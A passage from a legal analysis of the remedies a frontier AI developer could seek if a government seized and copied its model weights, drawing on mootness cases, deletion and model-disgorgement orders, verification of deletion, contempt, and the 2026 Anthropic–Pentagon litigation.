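Montgomery Ward, a huge mail-order and department-store company, refused to obey federal labour rulings during the Second World War. On 25 April 1944 President Roosevelt ordered the seizure of its Chicago facilities, and soldiers carried its chief executive out of his office. The government also went to court to stop the company from interfering. The seizure was unpopular, and the government returned the business in less than two weeks (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020, *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*). The court then dismissed the case, which the judge had heard but not decided.

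That December Roosevelt had the Army seize company property in nine cities. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that the wartime seizure statute covered producers but not retailers. It also rejected the government's claim of inherent power. A divided appeals court reversed, reading "production" broadly enough to include the company's handling and transport of goods. The company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

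The government returned the stores at 11:59 p.m. on 18 October 1945, the day before it filed its response. On 5 November, in *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court accepted the case, vacated the appeals court's judgment and ordered a dismissal for mootness, all in two sentences. The government may not have been trying to avoid a ruling, although the timing suggests it. The war had just ended, and the government had won in the appeals court and, Waxman and Weitzman think, would probably have won again.

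The dispute over the Dollar family's shipping shares became moot because the two sides settled. The family had won in court, but Time's *Shipping Defeat for Dollar* reports that the line's president, on the Justice Department's orders, refused to hand over the company. Under the settlement, according to the Federal Maritime Board's *Annual Report 1952* (1952), the two sides would sell the disputed shares and split the proceeds equally if these exceeded $14 million, or split the shares themselves if there was no sale. The winning bid was $18.4 million, according to Time, so each side's half would have been $9.2 million. In *Sawyer v. Dollar* (1952), the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed as moot. It gave no explanation, but the settlement had left nothing for a court to decide about who owned the shares.

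A developer could also settle, but on different terms. Because both sides could keep the weights, they would mostly bargain over a licence and what officials could do under it.

A more recent case shows that returning property can end a lawsuit. In *Alvarez v. Smith* (2009), six people sued because Illinois officials could hold seized cars and cash for months before starting court proceedings. By the time the Supreme Court heard the case, the state had returned all three cars and the disputes over the cash had ended. Both sides still disagreed about the law and told the justices that the case was live, but the Court held that it was moot because the legal question no longer affected the six people more than anyone else in Illinois.

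### Copies the government keeps

While investigating the taxes of the Church of Scientology's founder, the Internal Revenue Service sought two tapes of conversations between Church officials and their lawyers. A state court clerk had the tapes, and a federal judge ordered the clerk to produce them. The Church appealed but could not get a stay, so the IRS received copies while the appeal was pending. The appeals court then dismissed the appeal as moot.

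In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the appeal was not moot. The Court accepted that no court could remove what agents had learned from the tapes, but a court could still order the IRS to return or destroy its copies, and this "partial remedy" was enough. The Ninth Circuit then put the appeal back on its schedule in *United States v. Zolin* (1993).

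This case is the developer's best precedent on mootness, and it largely resolves the concern that irreversible copying would leave a court with nothing to order. Although the government could end the Montgomery Ward case by leaving the stores, leaving the data centre would not end a case about weights if the government still had copies.

The Church's interest was in privacy, whereas a developer's is mainly commercial. That difference probably matters less than it seems, because the Court also said that taxpayers have a possessory interest in their records. Companies have relied on similar reasoning. In the Fifth Circuit's *Harbor Healthcare System, L.P. v. United States of America* (2021), the government had seized 3.59 terabytes of a company's data, including confidential communications with its lawyers. The court held that the company "remains injured as long as the government retains its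 privileged documents." Weights have no such privilege, so a court could limit that holding to privileged material.

The government would prefer to rely on the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Phillips v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2023). Three people sued to make federal agencies delete records compiled about them during a surveillance programme at the Mexican border. The court held that keeping records, even unlawfully obtained ones, does not by itself injure someone enough to let them sue. They must also show something such as a substantial risk of tangible harm or an injury like those courts have traditionally recognised.

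A developer could probably show more harm from retained copies than the plaintiffs in *Phillips* could. The records in that case contained names, birthdays and other information that was mostly public or already in police databases, while secret weights are valuable because other people do not have them. *Phillips* was also about standing, which is whether a plaintiff has enough at stake to bring a case, and the court described mootness as the more flexible doctrine. A developer would therefore do better to sue while officials still control its machines than to wait for their return and sue over the copies alone. It must show standing for each kind of relief, so its complaint should ask from the start for the return or deletion of copies and derived models.

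A derived model could keep the case alive even after the original files were gone. *Phillips* describes an earlier case about a man whose home the government had unlawfully searched, in which its continued possession of "derivative material" counted as a present injury. (He lost for a different reason: a settlement had limited what he could ask for.)

Mootness is harder to decide if officials have deleted every file but remember what they learned. The developer could still ask for an order barring them from using that knowledge. In *Church of Scientology*, the Court did not decide whether such an order was available. It said the order would bring the parties closer to where they started, but might be an impermissible advisory opinion because the IRS might never use the information. A developer with evidence that officials were using its methods to train another model would have a much better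 case than one that only suspected they might.

### How the government might try to end the case

The government's simplest option would be to return the servers, keep a copy of the weights and argue that the case is moot under *Alvarez*. That argument should fail, because the car owners in *Alvarez* got everything back, and Illinois could not have kept a copy of a car. Government lawyers in Washington might do better with a 2013 D.C. Circuit case, in which the court found a dispute over privileged material moot after the owner had recovered its property. The Fifth Circuit distinguished that case in *Harbor*, where the government was still refusing to give the property back. A developer would argue that the government is likewise refusing to give property back if it keeps copies of the weights.

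A claim to have deleted everything would be more serious, because if it were true, the developer would already have most of what it could win. The judge would want evidence, and might start with a sworn certificate like the one in *Richman*, where the order reprinted by FindLaw required the attorney general or her designee to certify that the government had kept no extra copies.

Even a true certificate might not be enough, because officials could take the weights again. The government faced a similar problem in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, sued over his placement on the No Fly List. The government took him off it in 2016 and later promised not to return him to the list based on "currently available information". The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not make the case moot. To make a case moot by voluntarily stopping the challenged conduct, a defendant has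 to show that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again. Otherwise, it could stop, get the case dismissed and resume (Howe, 2024, *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward*).

The promise failed because it covered only what Fikre had already done, so the government might list him again if he did something similar. Similarly, a promise never to retake this year's weights would do little to rule out a seizure of next year's model, which is the one officials would want by then. A statement that the Pentagon has no present need for the weights should fail too. A formal decision to abandon the claim of inherent power would presumably be stronger evidence that the case is moot, although the test under *Fikre* is what the government will do, not whether it repudiates what it did.

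The Court called its ruling provisional, and the government could offer further evidence later. According to The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case*, the government had warned that keeping such cases alive might force it to disclose classified information. The Court let Fikre's case continue anyway. But Justice Alito wrote separately that he did not think the government had to disclose such information to prove mootness, and a defense department would surely rely on his opinion.

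If the judge did find that the government had given up everything, the developer could try another exception. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that is "capable of repetition" while "evading review", meaning that the conduct ends too quickly to litigate and the same plaintiff is likely to face it again. Montgomery Ward's experience fits this exception closely, because the first seizure ended before the judge ruled and the second began about eight months later. In *Alvarez* the Court refused to apply the exception, partly because nothing suggested that police would seize those six people's property again. A frontier developer has a stronger argument, since only a few companies have weights a government would want, and each keeps making new models.

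The other reason in *Alvarez* was that car owners could sue for damages, so the practice did not evade review. Government lawyers would find that argument awkward here because they would be conceding that the developer could recover money, which they might want to dispute in the compensation case. Disputing it, though, would make the seizure look more like something that evades review.

A claim for money can prevent mootness, because a court can still order payment for a past injury after the government returns the property. But the claim has to be part of the case, and the owners in *Alvarez* asked for damages only after the appeals court had ruled, which was too late to prevent mootness in the Supreme Court. A developer's claim for just compensation would also normally go to a different court, the Court of Federal Claims. That lawsuit could continue even if the one seeking deletion became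 moot.

If the weights leaked publicly, a judge could still order officials to destroy their copies, so the case would not automatically be moot, but the order would achieve very little because anyone could download the same file. If officials no longer had copies, the developer would struggle to identify a useful order against them. The Fifth Circuit dismissed an appeal as moot in a comparable situation. The Times-Picayune newspaper wanted documents returned or destroyed after disclosing them to a judge for private review, but its opponent had never received them. The court distinguished *Church of Scientology*, where the IRS had the tapes and could give them up.

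Compensation would matter more after a leak. The developer would have a good takings claim under *Monsanto* if officials had deliberately published the weights, but might recover nothing if they had only been careless.

Congress could also authorise the seizure after it happened. Truman reported the steel seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress did nothing. If it had passed a law letting him keep the mills, a court order returning them would have been pointless, because Sawyer could have taken them back immediately. A law authorising the government to hold a developer's weights would have much the same effect on the claim that the president lacked authority. Strictly, the developer might lose that claim rather than see it become moot, but either way it would not get the order.

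Some claims would survive. The Fourth Amendment claim would remain because Congress cannot authorise an unreasonable seizure. The statute might also set limits on use that officials had already broken. The developer would find it easier to get paid, at least for the period the law covered.

### What happens to the earlier rulings

When a case becomes moot on appeal, the appeals court usually vacates the ruling below as well as ending the case. This practice is called Munsingwear vacatur, after *United States v. Munsingwear* (1950). The government had lost a price-control case, and its appeal became moot when price controls on the product ended. It did not ask the appeals court to vacate the ruling, and the ruling then blocked its related claim for damages. The Supreme Court denied it relief, saying any hardship was "preventable" because vacatur was the established practice.

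Courts vacate judgments in moot cases because a party should not be bound by a ruling it cannot get reviewed. But vacating the judgment could also cancel a deletion order that protects the developer. If the appeals court wrongly believed that officials had deleted everything, the developer would lose the order while it still needed it.

A government might well prefer vacatur to a final decision. An appeals court ruling that presidents have no inherent power to seize weights would, unless it was vacated, bind the trial courts below it the next time a president tried. The Congressional Research Service's *Warrantless Seizures in Forfeiture Cases* (2012) notes that federal forfeiture law resembled the Illinois law in *Alvarez*, so federal law might have had to change if the appeals court's view had prevailed. Returning the cars removed that pressure, although the Supreme Court found no sign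 that officials had returned them for that reason.

If the government loses and then deletes its copies, it should not be able to have the ruling vacated. Under *Bancorp* (1994), a party that makes a case moot by its own voluntary action, such as settling, normally cannot have the ruling against it vacated. A settlement like the Dollar family's would now usually leave the earlier judgment in place.

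But the line is easy to dispute. The government could argue that it deleted the weights because the emergency had ended, just as the end of price controls had ended the dispute in *Munsingwear*. In *Alvarez*, the majority vacated the ruling because the state had dropped its forfeiture cases separately from the federal lawsuit. Justice Stevens objected that returning the cars was still the state's choice.

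Judges still disagree about when to vacate a decision after a case becomes moot. In the Second Circuit's *American Association of University Professors v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026), the government and two unions jointly asked for vacatur, and a dissenting judge would have refused because the unions had caused the mootness. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Jackson Really Does Not Like Munsingwear Vacatur* describes a related objection from Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who opposes routinely vacating a decision when the side that won it has ended the case. *Canceling Appellate Precedent* (2025) argues that the Supreme Court's recent choices about vacatur have depended almost entirely on the ideological direction of the lower court's ruling.

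The government also asked for vacatur in the Ninth Circuit's *National TPS Alliance v. Noem* (2026). It had lost an appeal over temporary protection for Venezuelans, in a published opinion, and then lost again in the trial court. It argued that the second loss had made the first one moot, so the Ninth Circuit should vacate its opinion. The plaintiffs replied that the court had published the opinion before any mootness arose.

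According to the *Neese v. Kennedy Reply Brief* (2025), the Solicitor General has argued that the Supreme Court should vacate only in cases it would otherwise have been likely to hear. This limit would hardly protect a developer, since the Court would almost certainly want to hear a case about a president seizing a frontier model.

A vacated opinion can still influence judges. In his 1952 dissent in the steel case, Chief Justice Vinson cited the appeals court's Montgomery Ward decision to support a president's inherent power to seize property, although the Supreme Court had vacated that decision seven years earlier.

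## What a court can order after it finds the copying unlawful

A developer that won its case would ask for a permanent injunction. The test is much the same as for a preliminary injunction, except that the developer no longer has to show it is likely to win. The judge then has to decide exactly what officials must do. An order to return the files would give the developer something it already has, so the developer would also want officials to delete their copies and any derived models, stop using them, keep staff who were exposed to the files away from related work, and let an outsider check that they have complied.

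### Returning or deleting the files

Rule 41(g) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets people ask a federal court for property that the government took in an unlawful search or seizure. The owner files a motion in the district where the seizure happened, and the judge must hear evidence on any fact that matters to the decision. If the owner faces no criminal charges, courts treat the motion as a civil request for an equitable order. Many of them then consider four things:

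1. whether the government showed "callous disregard" for the owner's constitutional rights;
2. whether the owner has an interest in the property and a need for it;
3. whether the owner would suffer irreparable injury without it;
4. whether the owner has an adequate remedy at law, such as damages.

If the owner wins, the judge must order the property's return but may attach conditions. Courts have let the government keep copies of records when it returns the originals, but a return on that condition would be useless to a developer. According to the official notes to the rule, fairness may sometimes justify making the government return or destroy every copy.

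*Richman v. United States* is a recent example of the stronger order. The FBI's 2017 copy of Daniel Richman's computer contained every file on it, including backups of his phone and tablet. Richman had agreed that agents could search it only to find and delete four memos by James Comey, the former FBI director. In 2019 and 2020 the government got warrants to search the copy and to collect files from Richman's university email and iCloud accounts, but it could not later show that it had separated the files the warrants covered from the rest. In September 2025, while prosecutors were preparing a case against Comey, an agent went through a disc holding the full contents of two of Richman's devices.

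Richman filed his motion on 26 November 2025 and asked for a temporary restraining order on 5 December. The next day Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia told the government to find and secure the files and not to open or share them. On 12 December she ordered it to hand over the copy of the computer, the email and iCloud files, every further copy, and anything "directly obtained or extracted" from them. The government could first make one complete copy and leave it under seal with the federal court in eastern Virginia, where prosecutors would need a new search warrant to see it. Kollar-Kotelly would not let the government hold that copy itself because it had already failed to protect the files from an unlawful search. The law professor Orin Kerr, in *Searching Old Digital Haystacks* (2025), called the remedy novel.

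The government had three days to certify that it had complied, but it took 47. One difficulty was that the files had spread. The blog emptywheel, which is highly critical of the Justice Department, quotes a motion about this in its post *The Government Attempts to Gag Dan Richman*. In the motion, government lawyers said that staff held parts of the files they had printed, emailed or saved on their own machines. The lawyers asked whether they had to give all of those to Richman or destroy them.

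The government also sent the sealed copy to the wrong place. On or shortly after 15 December, while still under the order not to share the files, it gave a complete copy to a classified information security officer in Washington. On 18 December it told the judge, Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, and asked to leave a copy with the Justice Department's own Litigation Security Group instead of the Virginia court. Kollar-Kotelly refused in a second opinion on 23 December. The government had also objected that one of Comey's memos was now classified, so the judge let officials delete that memo from what they returned and suggested that they deliver the court's copy in a sealed evidence bag, for storage in a secure room. On 27 December, Kollar-Kotelly (2025) forbade them to search the files for other classified material without a warrant.

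By 20 January 2026, the judge had counted five government requests for more time. The docket of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia shows that the government filed its certificate of compliance on 28 January and that the judge let it delete more material on 20 February, as a late-January order had evidently anticipated. The ban on opening or sharing the files continued until the government certified compliance, which probably limited the harm from the delay. A developer would need the same protection, since otherwise officials could keep using the model while their lawyers asked for extensions.

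The government said the December order required it to "delete or destroy evidence", but Kollar-Kotelly insisted that the order only required it to return property. For digital files the two differ little, because officials cannot return a file saved on an office computer without deleting it from that computer. By February the government was asking for permission to delete. A developer should ask for deletion explicitly.

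Rule 41(g) is a rule of criminal procedure, so it might not apply if a president took the weights for defense purposes. That probably matters little, because a court can grant the same relief in an ordinary civil suit. Kollar-Kotelly also tested her order against general principles of equity and compared it to old English actions for recovering goods. The developer would have more trouble with the four factors. A company cannot point to medical records or clients' confidences, which were much of the reason the judge thought damages inadequate for Richman. Officials who relied on legal advice in a claimed emergency would also deny callous disregard, but the judge in *Richman* found it even though prosecutors had told the agent that the search was legal.

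### Forbidding use

Richman also asked the court to bar the government from "using or relying on in any way" the information in his files. Kollar-Kotelly refused. She thought returning the files would largely cure the injury to his privacy, and stopping agents from following leads about other people would do little more for him. She also thought precedent prevented her from limiting the evidence in someone else's prosecution.

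In August 2026 prosecutors in Florida subpoenaed Richman to testify before a grand jury. *A “Grand” Embarrassment at the Justice Department* (Bower, 2026) describes a court filing according to which the lawyer overseeing the investigation called him "definitely a target". In December 2025, emptywheel had written that lawyers in that Florida district were among those who had shared the files. This does not show that the investigation relied on the files, but Richman would have trouble finding out if it did.

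Neither of Kollar-Kotelly's reasons applies very well to weights. Use of the model is a large part of the developer's own injury, because the developer loses control over what its model does. A ban would not usually interfere with a criminal case, unless prosecutors were using the model to investigate one.

A ban on use also covers copies that nobody has listed, while under a deletion order nobody can delete those copies until someone finds them. Running a large model is also harder to hide than storing it. A 2-terabyte model fits on a pocket-sized drive, but loading it for normal use takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or about four standard servers. A secret project could manage that, but a service for a whole department would need far more chips, and thousands of people would know about it.

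A ban's weakness is that it depends on officials obeying it and knowing what their own staff are doing. In the Social Security case, some access to personal data continued after a judge prohibited it, and the government admitted this only months later.

### Deleting derived models

*Richman* is less helpful for models that officials make from the weights. Kollar-Kotelly explained that agents had to hand over printed text messages but not memoranda they had written after reading the messages. A seized model with some further training seems closer to the printed messages, because most of its weights are nearly the same as the original's. A distilled model is more like a memorandum, because it is trained on the original's outputs and doesn't contain the original's weights.

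The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected Facebook users' data, to delete the data and the products made from it, including "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part" from the data (quoted in Jotwell). Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) names the FTC's May 2021 order against Everalbum as the next example. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC made it destroy the resulting models and some of the pictures.

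The FTC then used the remedy against the weight-loss company WW and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose app had illegally collected personal information from children under 13. According to DataEthics' *Deceptive Data Practices Can Lead to AI Model Destruction*, the settlement required them to delete the information, destroy any model developed even partly from it, and pay $1.5 million. An FTC commissioner quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024) reasoned that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from "any algorithm developed using it". Christina Lee's article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that other regulators and private litigants have since begun asking for the remedy, and that its scope has grown considerably.

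These orders give a developer useful wording to borrow, since "in whole or in part" would cover a distilled model. They are weaker evidence that deletion works, because the Everalbum and WW orders were settlements and the companies confirmed their own compliance. The FTC could seek heavy penalties from a company that lied, but not from a defense department. A court would also have to rely on its own equitable authority to order destruction, because the FTC was using a power that Congress had given it.

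Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues in *Ordering Model Deletion* that deleting a model would probably be disproportionate and contrary to law in a variety of cases, including the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI. Newspaper articles make up only a small part of the text used to train a large chatbot, so deleting the whole model would destroy much that had nothing to do with the newspaper.

Deletion is much easier to justify for a model made by further training the seized one, because nearly everything in it came from the developer. It can be harder to justify for distillation, where officials train their own model on text the seized model generated. Suppose that text made up 10 billion of the 10 trillion words in the training data, or 0.1%. Deleting the whole model looks excessive at that share, but the share may understate what the seized model contributed, because a small number of excellent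 worked solutions can improve a model's reasoning a lot. The developer would want an expert to compare the model with an earlier version trained without that text, if officials had kept one.

The government might instead offer machine unlearning, which means adjusting a model to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining it from scratch. That could be a reasonable compromise for the model with 0.1% distilled text, although current methods are imperfect and hard to check. It makes no sense for a model built directly on the seized weights, because removing their influence would leave nothing useful.

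### Restricting people

Courts in private trade-secret cases have gone further than *Richman* in dealing with what people remember. In 2017 Waymo, a self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, sued Uber, alleging that Anthony Levandowski, a leading Waymo engineer, had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files just before leaving to found a company that Uber later bought. That May, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco found the evidence of downloading compelling. He let Uber's self-driving programme continue, but ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from all work on lidar, the laser sensors that help such cars see.

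Alsup also ordered Uber to stop anyone from using the files and to return them. Uber had to account under oath for everyone who had seen or heard about the files' contents, and to produce a log of Levandowski's communications about lidar. He let Waymo's lawyers and an expert inspect Uber's ongoing lidar work.

The order soon led Uber to fire Levandowski, at the end of May, after he refused to cooperate with its investigation. He was probably the person who knew most, but the order could not make him talk. He invoked his right not to incriminate himself and never gave Waymo a full account. Uber maintained that the files had never reached its servers. The companies settled in February 2018, and Waymo received Uber shares worth about $245 million and a promise that Uber would not use Waymo's confidential information.

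Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, obtained a similar restriction in *xAI v. Li*. It sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI, then renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. The following month a federal judge in California temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI and ordered him to give up devices and accounts for inspection. In AI, restricting what someone can work on can easily amount to barring them from the job. OpenAI would have hired Li to work only on generative AI, whereas lidar was just one part of Uber's cars.

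Both orders were interim relief, but a final judgment could include similar terms. In a case against a government, a judge might name the officials who had worked closely with the weights and bar them from federal model-building for a year. They could still use ordinary commercial models and do other technical work. The government would object that judges should not assign its staff, and that it has few people with the necessary skills. The officials might also have a fair complaint, because unlike Levandowski they would have been following orders.

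A judge would probably be more willing to restrict contractors than the government. If a contractor helped officials run the seized model and also built its own models, the developer's know-how could end up with a competitor. A court order temporarily barring staff exposed to that know-how from working on the contractor's commercial models would address that danger without interfering with the government's own work.

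### Proving that the copies are gone

Officials can prove that they have destroyed a particular copy by shredding or overwriting the drive while the developer's expert watches. If the drive only ever held an encrypted file, they can instead destroy every copy of the key. These steps do not show whether another copy exists on a drive that nobody has mentioned.

Even a good search would struggle once the weights had spread. Suppose officials made 20 copies and a search had a 95% chance of finding each one. If those chances were independent, the chance of finding all 20 would be

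$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

An official who wanted to hide a copy would make the odds worse by putting it where inspectors were least likely to look.

Logs are most useful when an inspector can compare their record of every time a machine read or sent the weights with a list of every copy officials say they deleted. If the logs record 14 transfers to separate machines and officials account for only 12 copies, someone needs to explain the other two. The comparison works only for machines that kept complete logs from the beginning.

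Hardware controls can go further, but mostly if they are in place before the copying. Some modern chips support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the machine. The chip produces a signed statement about the software it is running, and the owner releases the decryption key only if the statement is satisfactory. Officials who copied the protected files would have only encrypted data, and the developer could refuse to release the key again. However, researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several leading versions of this protection with equipment costing less than $1,000. A government that had seized the servers would have that access. It might also have, or claim to have, the legal power to make the developer hand over the key.

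Cryptographers have worked on ways to prove deletion directly. In a proof of secure erasure, a checker sends a device enough random data to fill all its storage, then asks questions about that data. The device can answer reliably only if it has overwritten everything it held before. This can work well when the checker knows the device's full capacity, but the owner may have already copied the old contents to another device. In 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described a way to encrypt data in quantum states so that the holder can prove it has given up the ability to read the data. Their method works because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Model weights are ordinary files, so the holder can copy them before giving any proof.

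Inspectors could look for derived models as well as files. They might give a suspect model thousands of obscure prompts and check whether it made the same unusual mistakes as the developer's model. A close match would be good evidence of a connection. However, the inspectors would need access to the suspect model, and further training could remove many of the similarities.

Courts have occasionally had outside experts inspect a federal agency's computers. *Cobell v. Norton* was a lawsuit over the Interior Department's mismanagement of money it held in trust for Native Americans. In 2001, security experts working for a court-appointed special master tested the department's systems and broke in, and the judge ordered the department to disconnect the systems holding trust data from the internet. But in 2003 the D.C. Circuit held that the judge had gone too far by appointing a monitor, over the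 department's objection, with broad freedom to investigate its internal affairs. A developer would therefore do better to ask for an inspection of listed systems over a fixed period than for a monitor with open-ended access to the Pentagon.

### Classified systems and contempt

The Pentagon would probably run a seized model on classified systems, whose locations and uses might be secret. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence in court if disclosing it would endanger national security. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which three widows sought the accident report on a military plane crash. The head of the department concerned must personally claim the privilege. The judge must then decide, if possible without forcing the government to reveal the secrets, whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure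 would expose military secrets.

The privilege should not prevent the developer from winning, because a judge can decide whether a president had legal authority to take the weights without knowing what officials did with them. But the privilege could seriously weaken the remedy. An inspector needs to know which machines held the weights, who used them and what models they produced, and the government could call all of that secret.

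In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the courts could not decide who was to blame for a failed Navy contract because the evidence involved secrets about stealth aircraft. The Supreme Court left the money where it had been when the lawsuit began. A similar approach to weights would leave the copies with the government. But the Court limited its decision to disputes over government contracts. Defense contractors agree to share the risk of secrecy, and a developer whose weights officials had seized would not have done so.

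A judge could reduce the problem by appointing a special master with a security clearance to report on compliance in secret, although the executive branch decides who gets a clearance. Federal judges don't need a clearance, but few could search a data centre. In *Richman*, a single classified memo complicated compliance for weeks, even though the judge already knew roughly what the files were.

If officials disobey, the judge can hold them in contempt. Civil contempt pressures them to comply, usually through daily fines or jail until they do. Criminal contempt punishes them for past disobedience, but a president can pardon it. Judges have these powers over federal officials but have rarely been able to use them fully.

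Officials can obey a court order in form while resisting it in substance, as they did in the fight over the Dollar family's shipping shares. The family received its share certificates, but the officials' allies kept control of the company. In 1951, in *Sawyer v. Dollar*, the D.C. Circuit held Charles Sawyer and several other officials in contempt. None went to jail, and a settlement ended the case in 1952. In *Cobell*, the trial judge held Interior Secretary Gale Norton in contempt in 2002, but the D.C. Circuit reversed the contempt ruling the next year.

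These cases are fairly typical. The law professor Nicholas Parrillo surveyed contempt proceedings against federal agencies in a 2018 article, *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, and found that higher courts almost always blocked fines and imprisonment. He also found that officials still took contempt findings seriously because of the shame and professional damage. Fear of those consequences could work reasonably well on a government lawyer who had to certify falsely that copies had been deleted.

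A more basic problem with contempt is that violations involving weights would be hard to prove. The Dollar family could prove that it did not control its company, because the people in charge refused to leave. A developer would have to prove that officials had kept a copy it had never seen, on a machine it could not inspect. Without a whistleblower or a leak, it might never have enough evidence to ask for a fine.

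### How the orders compare

Before the seizure, the developer was the only holder of its weights, controlled how they were used, and had a lead over its rivals. The table ranks the possible orders by how much of that position each would restore, assuming officials mostly obey but may be careless. No court has made this comparison, and a different kind of seizure could change the ranking.

| Rank | Order | What the developer regains | What the government may still have |
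|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete the weights and any models made by further training them | Most of its secrecy and control | Unlisted copies |
| 2 | Stop using the weights and anything made from them | Control over use, and most of its lead | Files that could leak |
| 3 | Delete distilled models | Part of its lead | Models it has not disclosed |
| 4 | Keep exposed staff off related work | Some time before others can apply its know-how | The know-how itself |
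| 5 | Return what was taken | Its machines, if officials removed them | Copies of everything |
| 6 | Allow independent inspection | Nothing directly | Whatever the inspector misses |

Deletion ranks above a ban on use because a deleted copy cannot leak, and officials cannot start using it again under a new president. The deletion order needs to cover models made by further training the copy, since officials who kept one of those would have hardly any need for the original. Inspection ranks last only because it restores nothing by itself. The top three orders would be much less useful without it, and a developer that could get only two orders should probably choose deletion and inspection.

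The ranking also depends on how long the case has taken. After a few weeks, the weights may be the most valuable thing officials have. After a year, free models may outperform the copied one, and the developer may have more to lose from what officials have built with the weights and what their contractors have learned.

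## Whether courts should hear these cases faster

A court can review a seizure of model weights before officials act, or within hours or weeks afterward. The argument for speed is that review does the most good before an irreversible step. Copying the weights is irreversible, so a judge should hear the developer before officials copy anything.

The speed of copying is a good argument for holding a hearing before a seizure, but a weaker one for ruling faster afterwards. Copying the weights takes about half an hour, so a ruling six hours later is too late to prevent the first copy, just as a ruling six weeks later would be. The earlier ruling can still limit how the copy is used.

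Whether a judge should move quickly also depends on what is being decided. In an afternoon, a judge can order both sides to leave everything as it is, without knowing who is right. Deciding whether a president had the power to take the weights is harder.

### How fast courts have moved

The Supreme Court has occasionally decided major cases about executive action quickly. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The *Times* printed its first article on 13 June. The government sued two days later and got a temporary restraining order the same day. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on 25 June, heard argument the next day, and ruled for the newspapers on 30 June.

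*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) came out of the agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran. On 19 January 1981 President Carter ordered the transfer of Iranian assets that American creditors had tied up in lawsuits. The United States had promised to finish the transfer by 19 July. An engineering firm that Iran owed over $3 million sued in April. The Supreme Court upheld the president's actions on 2 July, 17 days before the deadline.

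The TikTok case, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), also had a deadline. A law signed on 24 April 2024 effectively banned the app in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court upheld the law on 17 January. (Three days later a new president ordered officials not to enforce it for 75 days.)

The table compares these cases with the steel seizure and with Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply-chain risk. The last column uses the earlier rough assumption that a copied model's advantage falls linearly to zero over 134 days.

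| Case | Challenged act | Days to final ruling | What limited the harm meanwhile | Share of a copied model's advantage used up by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers | First article, 13 June 1971 | 17 | Court orders against further publication | 24% |
| Steel seizure | Seizure, 8 April 1952 | 55 | A ban on changing wages, from day 25 | 65% |
| *Dames & Moore* | President's order, 19 January 1981 | 164 | A July deadline, and an injunction protecting the firm's claim | All |
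| Anthropic | Designation, 27 February 2026 | 210 to the appeals court's ruling, with a rehearing request pending | An injunction in California, nothing in Washington | All |
| TikTok | Law signed, 24 April 2024 | 268 | A grace period in the law | All |

Even if the courts had moved as fast as they did in the Pentagon Papers case, officials with a copied model would have had about a quarter of the benefit before the final ruling. At any of the other speeds, they would have had most or all of it.

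Judicial review worked tolerably well in the older cases and TikTok because something else delayed the irreversible step while the judges considered the case. A developer would have no such protection unless a judge ordered it or officials agreed to wait. In *Dames & Moore* and TikTok, the Court also had to decide quickly because of a date set by an agreement or a statute. Officials who already had the weights would face no deadline and would benefit from every week of delay.

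In the Pentagon Papers case, the government itself argued that disclosure could never be undone. A judge accepted this as a reason to halt the *Times*'s publication on the first day of the case, even though orders against publishing are especially hard to justify under the Constitution. The government would find it awkward to argue that a developer making the same point about its weights should wait. Such an order has limits, though. While judges restrained the *Times* and then the *Washington Post*, other newspapers obtained parts of the study and printed them.

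### The Anthropic litigation of 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best recent evidence of how courts treat an urgent case about a frontier model, though the comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon was trying to get rid of a model rather than seize one.

On 27 February 2026, the day after Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that two procurement statutes allow such designations and that no American company was known to have received one. Hegseth used both statutes. One sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, so on 9 March Anthropic filed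 one lawsuit there and another in California.

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after the company sued. She restored the position before the announcements but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay.

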